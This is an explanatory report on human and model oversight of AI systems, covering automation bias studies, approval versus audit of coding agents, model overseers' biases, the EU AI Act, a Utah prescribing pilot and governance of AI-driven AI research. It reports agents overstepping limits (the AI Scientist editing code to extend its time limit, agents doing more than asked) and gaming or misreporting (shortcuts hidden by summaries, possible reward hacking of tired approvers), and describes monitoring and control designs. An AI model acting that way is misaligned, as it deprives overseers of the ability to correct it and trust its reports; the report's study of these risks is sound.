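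People given the list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. For example, if a translation from Lojban got six words right and the seventh wrong, looking up the first six would make the whole answer seem correct.

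Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people in the main study, who had seen the answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited these ten people separately, and the group is too small for firm conclusions. But scores in the main study clustered around GPT-4's accuracy, as they would if most people ended up following it.

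Neither study tested elaborate methods such as a full debate. Recchia and colleagues write that their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. They do give later methods a baseline to beat, the accuracy of a person who simply accepts the model's answer.

### When deferring is sensible

Someone who knows no Lojban and has a model that is right 75% of the time may have no better option than to believe it. In the first study, people would have gained four points by always doing so. Whether a reviewer can do better depends on the same condition as when a model revises its own answers. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $h$ the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and $f$ the share of its right answers that she spoils, she improves on the model only if

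$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For a model that is right 75% of the time, the ratio $h/f$ has to exceed three. In the first study, $h$ was 37.5% and $f$ was about 18%, so the ratio was only 2.1.

Partial deference may also explain an earlier, more hopeful result. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer otherwise. This is sensible, but it works only while people know things that the model does not, so people have less to contribute as models improve.

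Deferring to a model also makes sense only if it is as reliable in the case at hand as it usually is. Escalated cases are often the ones where the model's confidence is lowest, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to them. A medical system may also be reliable on familiar kinds of images but give wrong answers with high confidence on a kind it was not trained on.

The costs of the two mistakes may differ as well. If missing an error costs $k$ times as much as spoiling a right answer, the threshold falls to

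$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{k(1-a)}.$$

If a model is right 95% of the time and an error does as much harm as a false correction, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one for her objections to help overall. If an error does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1.9 times, and she can do more good than harm even if most of her objections are mistaken.

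Deferring to a model defeats the purpose of having people measure its errors. An auditor who always accepts its answers will report an error rate of zero, whatever the true rate, and a training label copied from the model teaches it nothing new. Deference is a worse problem when people are checking whether the model is deceiving its users. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may assume a model competent in many fields can also be trusted, but competence does not guarantee honesty.

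### What reduces over-reliance

Asking people to decide before they see the model's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). It also records the person's independent view, which an auditor needs to count the right answers that people abandoned. But both of Recchia and colleagues' studies asked for an answer first, and people still moved strongly towards the model's. The studies had no group that skipped this step, so it may have helped a little. People whose first answer was close to a guess had little reason to stand by it.

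Judging first is also of limited use when the person and the model make the same mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the researchers call "false confirmation". A system that closes a case whenever the person's first answer agrees with the model's would miss such errors.

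Showing people arguments for both sides has had mixed results. In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants who saw such arguments were better at spotting wrong answers than people who only talked to the model. But in Shi and colleagues' study, raters who saw three candidate answers, with a reason for each, corrected fewer errors than people who had no help. Several competing arguments may therefore be better than one recommendation but still worse than independent judgement. A person could answer alone first and read the arguments only if the model's answer differs.

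Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A quotation from the award letter is useful because the caseworker can check it against the letter in seconds, whereas a page of legal reasoning may only make a wrong conclusion more persuasive. The annotation experiment suggests that correcting an answer should also take no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click and an objection requires a written report, reviewers will let some errors through to avoid the extra work.

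Evidence conflicts on whether showing people the model's uncertainty helps. Goddard and colleagues list updated confidence levels among the features that can reduce automation bias. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people chose between uncrewed vehicles for a task with automated advice. More information about the automation made them better at using it, but seeing its confidence in the advice did not. A confidence figure can help only if it is lower when the model is wrong, and some of the judge models described earlier were over 90% confident while performing little better than chance. Goddard and colleagues also found support for providing information instead of a recommendation. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fact-checkers relied on an assistant more appropriately when it showed them only evidence.

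Incentives work best when people can check the answer. Payment may make them look harder, but they still need the legal or medical knowledge to judge what they find. *Check the box!* describes flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Adding a second crew member did not help, but telling people about the bias and encouraging them to verify the system did. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues found no effect from a possible £6 bonus, although it rewarded questioning strategies that a model could imitate rather than right answers. In the second study, the last 39 participants received $15 for each right answer, and doing research still made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

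Reducing workload should help with complacency, which occurs when other tasks compete for attention. Goddard and colleagues found that workload, task complexity and time limits all affect automation bias. The evidence on time pressure alone is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Among the pathologists, time pressure weakened false confirmation. Extra time helps only if people use it to look for evidence against the answer. Later participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did.

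Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on an AI system, but it cites no measurement of how well the drills work. A drill for caseworkers might mix 20 answers containing known errors with a larger number known to be right. The organisation could estimate $h$ from the errors and $f$ from the right answers, then work out whether its reviewers were improving on the model.

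A single drill would give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she caught 12 of the 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches misspelt names may still miss a false rule about work-study. The organisation must remove every planted error before an answer reaches a client.

### Model overseers have biases too

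An organisation might replace the human reviewer with a model, hoping to avoid these problems. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria and a set of customer reviews. In one of the 19 tasks, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. Each recommended restaurant either met every criterion or failed exactly one, in which case one of the reviews revealed the failure.

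The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. Some versions had no account, some had a short summary and some went through the criteria one by one. The most elaborate version included a claim that the assistant had rechecked one criterion, which for faulty recommendations was the one the restaurant failed. The overseers rejected more than 99% of faulty recommendations whether or not they saw an account, and nearly always identified the right fault. They showed no sign of the automation bias that a thorough account might be expected to cause.

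But the overseers also rejected many good recommendations. When the reviews did not identify the restaurant, they rejected 39% of good recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. Chen and colleagues interpret this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good work from bad from the amount of doubt needed to reject something. The overseers' ability hardly changed, but they needed less doubt to reject a recommendation. An accuracy score combines the two, so the overseers would look less capable even though they had mainly become more suspicious.

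The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models from Anthropic showed no reliable trend. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced the wrong rejections, and the overseers no longer reported being unable to match reviews to restaurants. Even with the labels, Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections rose from 25% to 65% as the account became more elaborate. Its average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

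In a self-correction loop, each of these wrong rejections would lead to a needless revision or take up a person's time. Chen and colleagues consider 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty. Adding a detailed account would prevent seven missed errors but cause 105 more wrong rejections, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

The experiment covered one subject, and the evidence of a fault was always in view, so a polished account might still help conceal a less visible error. Chen and colleagues did not test people, who might well become more trusting where these models became more suspicious. For overseers that prove susceptible, the researchers suggest removing or shortening the account beforehand. They also recommend testing overseers on work known to be good, because all five models would have scored nearly perfectly on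 a test made up only of planted errors.

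## Should people approve each step, or set the rules and audit the results?

The evidence favours human approval for a few large or irreversible decisions, and rules with audits for the many small ones. Both arrangements fail if the person responsible lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. Review also adds little safety if the reviewer accepts a model's errors, and wastes time if they reject good work. When to ask for a person's approval matters more with AI agents, systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or command line, because an agent can delete a file or send a payment before anyone has read its reasoning.

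### The case for approving each consequential step

An audit comes too late for mistakes that can't be undone. Suppose it examines a random 5% of an agent's actions. On average, the agent will have taken 20 faulty actions by the time the audit examines one of them. If those actions were letters misstating students' eligibility for food benefits, the agency can send corrections, but it can't recover deleted records that had no backup.

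Testing beforehand cannot cover everything either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to find their own way to a goal, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. People therefore need to assess some actions while the agent is working. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who had to approve the edit could have refused it, while someone who saw only the results might not have noticed it.

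Another argument, which does not depend on accuracy, is that a decision about someone's benefits or liberty should respond to that person's circumstances, and that an official can use discretion where a fixed rule fits badly. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes this as one reason governments want people to make the final decision, although he doubts that the arrangement works.

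### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

Most approval requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

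In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The opportunity from combining people with the classifier, as defined earlier, was about 0.6%.

Anthropic sells the product it tested. Its testers had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The study planted only dangerous commands, so it could not measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Data from real use point the same way but are weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that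 the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The way agents ask for approval is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script does. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Users may therefore approve a long series of requests more because they are tired than because they trust the agent.

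*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped answering routine approval requests to watch for signs of trouble, but the data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

People look harder at finished code, but their scrutiny may decline too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become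 more lenient.

Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so approval rates may have risen because the agents' code improved. They think habituation is more likely, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would have fewer faults to comment on. Planting known errors among the changes, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, would help separate the two explanations.

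### What rules and audits can do instead

People don't need to approve actions that an agent cannot take, so they can review less if the agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from everything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests for approval by 84%. The protection depends on someone having set the sandbox's boundary correctly.

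Approving a plan also replaces many small decisions with one. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users do engage with plans, although they may reject many because they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. A good plan also does not guarantee good execution. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the participants had asked. People who approve a plan therefore still need to compare it later with what the agent did.

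Whether a particular step deserves approval depends on the possible harm. Suppose a step is harmful with probability $p$, the approver stops a share $h$ of harmful steps, each one that goes ahead costs $L$, and each approval costs $c$. Leaving aside safe steps that the approver wrongly refuses, asking is worthwhile if

$$L > \frac{c}{p\,h}.$$

Asking a person to approve each step is worthwhile if a harmful step does more than about $735 of damage, assuming that one step in 1,000 is harmful, each approval takes ten cents' worth of a developer's time, and the person stops 13.6% of harmful steps. If a classifier already screens the steps, the person helps only by stopping harmful steps that the classifier misses. In Anthropic's test, that was six commands in 1,053, which raises the threshold to about $17,500. Fewer requests might make people more attentive. If they stopped half of the 116 commands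 that the classifier let through, and took no longer over each, the threshold would fall to about $1,800.

These numbers would justify asking a person about a change to a company's main database, but not about renaming a file. Anthropic similarly still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its classifier also has a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending private code to an outside destination. People decide once what belongs in that category, instead of judging each attempt.

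Audits can measure how often such rules fail, but auditors need to see what an agent did as well as what it produced. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to have completed a task until closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. An agent's summary may omit these problems, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the summary with the raw log of the agent's actions.

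### False assurance and misplaced blame

Requiring human oversight can do harm if it persuades people that a faulty system is safe. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. He found that these documents seldom cite evidence that people can provide the oversight described, and that most of the research suggests people cannot. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override the recommendations of risk assessment software, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing.

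Oversight can excuse a doubtful tool, as in *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, where the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and received a list of concerns about the software. Green objects that this gives judges contradictory instructions, to value the score for its accuracy but remember that it may be wrong, and to let it inform a sentence without determining it. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

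The overseer may also take the blame when the system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology instead.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and the operators shut off the backup pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they had to infer the amount of cooling water from a tank that stayed full while the reactor lost water. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

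Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus had already recognised the fault and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. Elish argues that the pilots had to take over at the worst moment, after automation had reduced their practice and awareness. A caseworker who has to approve hundreds of chatbot answers a day is in a similar position. She is responsible for any wrong answer she signs, whether or not she had time to check it.

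There are good replies to both critics. Green's own evidence includes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of a child-welfare screening tool's errors. Most of his evidence also predates today's language models. Nor does he want to leave decisions to machines; he proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. For a benefits chatbot, that evidence could come from testing whether reviewers catch planted errors. People would then exercise much of their judgement before the system answers anyone, although a public review could still approve a weak plan.

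Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) add in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be included for reasons other than catching errors. Their nine kinds of role include justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, being accountable for it and slowing the process down. They want the law to specify the role and to regulate the whole system of people and machines. A caseworker who never improves a chatbot's accuracy may still give the student someone to talk to and a way to appeal. But if that is her role, the agency should not count her as a safeguard against wrong answers.

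Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she acknowledges that operators do not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, a newspaper headline attributed the error to the computer, and patients and others sued the manufacturer. It is also reasonable to hold people accountable, as long as they had some control. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. Even a conscientious overseer cannot prevent harm if she cannot see what the system is doing or stop it.

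### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Even an overseer who starts with the right skills and authority may lose some of that skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make this likely. People using these agents have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, following long records that appear faster than anyone can read, and foreseeing side effects. They also get less practice at the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an "irony of automation", in which a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when she has to intervene. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, adds that professionals with a confident AI system may ask their colleagues for advice less often, and so lose another way of learning their job.

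Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user's click becomes part of the reward. The system may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easy to approve and hard to check. This would be reward hacking with a person as the judge, following the same pattern as the models that learned to exploit their judges' weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not demonstrate it in a particular product.

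They propose remedies for developers and for the organisations that use agents. Developers should have agents request approval only for actions that need judgement, automate the other checks and group related actions into a single review. At high-stakes moments, the software could ask the user to record a decision before seeing the agent's, or to name the assumption behind an approval. Organisations should provide breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also separate the people who approve an output from those who benefit from its approval. Planted errors can reveal when someone needs a rest or more training. So can falling review times, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Staff who know their employer is timing them could also wait before clicking.

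Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent's user must decide whether to authorize an action partway through a plan. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but argue that they are not enough, because explanations can increase trust in wrong answers and no interface can prevent exhaustion after a long session.

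The evidence for their argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention falls within a session, and Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with a slower decline over months. The evidence that overseeing agents erodes skill comes more from older forms of automation, users' own accounts and studies of other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their remedies together, and some could work against each other, since each question added to make users think is another prompt they may learn to click through.

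### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system produces. They must also remain alert to automation bias. These duties concern what overseers can do and do not require anyone to approve every output, so continuous monitoring with a way to stop the system could also satisfy them.

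People who know about automation bias may still be prone to it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system, though such instructions helped in some of the flight simulations described earlier. An organisation would learn more by measuring how many errors its overseers catch than by confirming that they attended training.

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The trade association Leaseurope gives the date for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028.

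### What evidence should allow less oversight?

People can also approve each step at first and switch to audits later. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

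The number of patients matters less than what the physicians find. If they check $n$ prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Patients checked, with no serious errors found | Highest plausible error rate | If physicians recognise only half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% |
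| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

A clean record for the first 100 patients would therefore rule out frequent serious errors, but not occasional ones. Before moving from approval to later review, the state should also know how quickly a physician can reach a patient and stop a treatment. Later review is reasonable here because using the wrong cream for a few days will usually do little harm. It would be a poor choice for isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

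For some patients, the physicians could make their own diagnosis before seeing the system's choice, so that their agreement is stronger evidence that the system is right. The pilot also needs reports from patients, because a prescription that looks sensible may cause a reaction or treat the wrong condition. It needs separate results for different groups too. If only 50 of the first 500 patients had dark skin, a perfect record among them would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6% for that group.

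Before relying on weekly samples, the state should check that they are large enough to reveal a decline. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, she has a 64% chance of examining at least one faulty prescription in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. The rules should also specify when to return to full approval, such as after a serious error, a new version of the model or an addition to the list of drugs.

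### When AI works on AI

AI companies face the same choice about the agents that help build their next models. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites the figure as a sign that AI may eventually improve itself without human involvement. People still supervised this work, but the percentage does not show which decisions they made. Anthropic also based the estimate on ratings from its own models. A record of how often people changed or rejected Claude's proposals, and of how those proposals turned out, would show more about how well people supervised the work.

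The role of people is easier to identify in an Anthropic experiment described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026). AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The failures were already well understood and measurable, so people made their most important judgements, about what counts as deception and how to score it, before the agents started looking for remedies. The agents' success is weaker evidence that they could choose the right failures to work on, since models did worse than researchers at a similar judgement in Baig and colleagues' test.

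According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. At each review, reviewers decide whether the evidence justifies wider use, but nobody has to approve each step of the model's training. A separate system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

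Ginns and colleagues propose a more elaborate combination of rules and approvals. Researchers would sort an AI system's expected actions by risk before a project began. Routine work would go ahead at full speed, while a change to the next model's training or to the tests it must pass would need a written case and human approval. All actions would go through a gateway that records and can stop them. One monitoring model would check every action, and a second, from a different company, would check all non-routine actions and a sample of the others. Any monitor could freeze the work, but only a person on an external review panel could restart it. People would also have to approve every new model the system produced.

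The paper applies the design to five hypothetical incidents based on behaviour seen in experiments, and concludes that it would stop three before they took effect. This was only a thought experiment. The plan also needs a developer to give a competitor's model access to its research, and the two companies' models might share errors, as many of the models in Kim and colleagues' study did.

Approving a new model is a rare decision, so reviewers could spend days on it instead of seconds. They would still depend on evidence that came largely from AI systems. If the model under review had helped write its own tests or summarize its results, the reviewers would need some tests that it had not seen and could not alter, and enough time to read the failed cases themselves.
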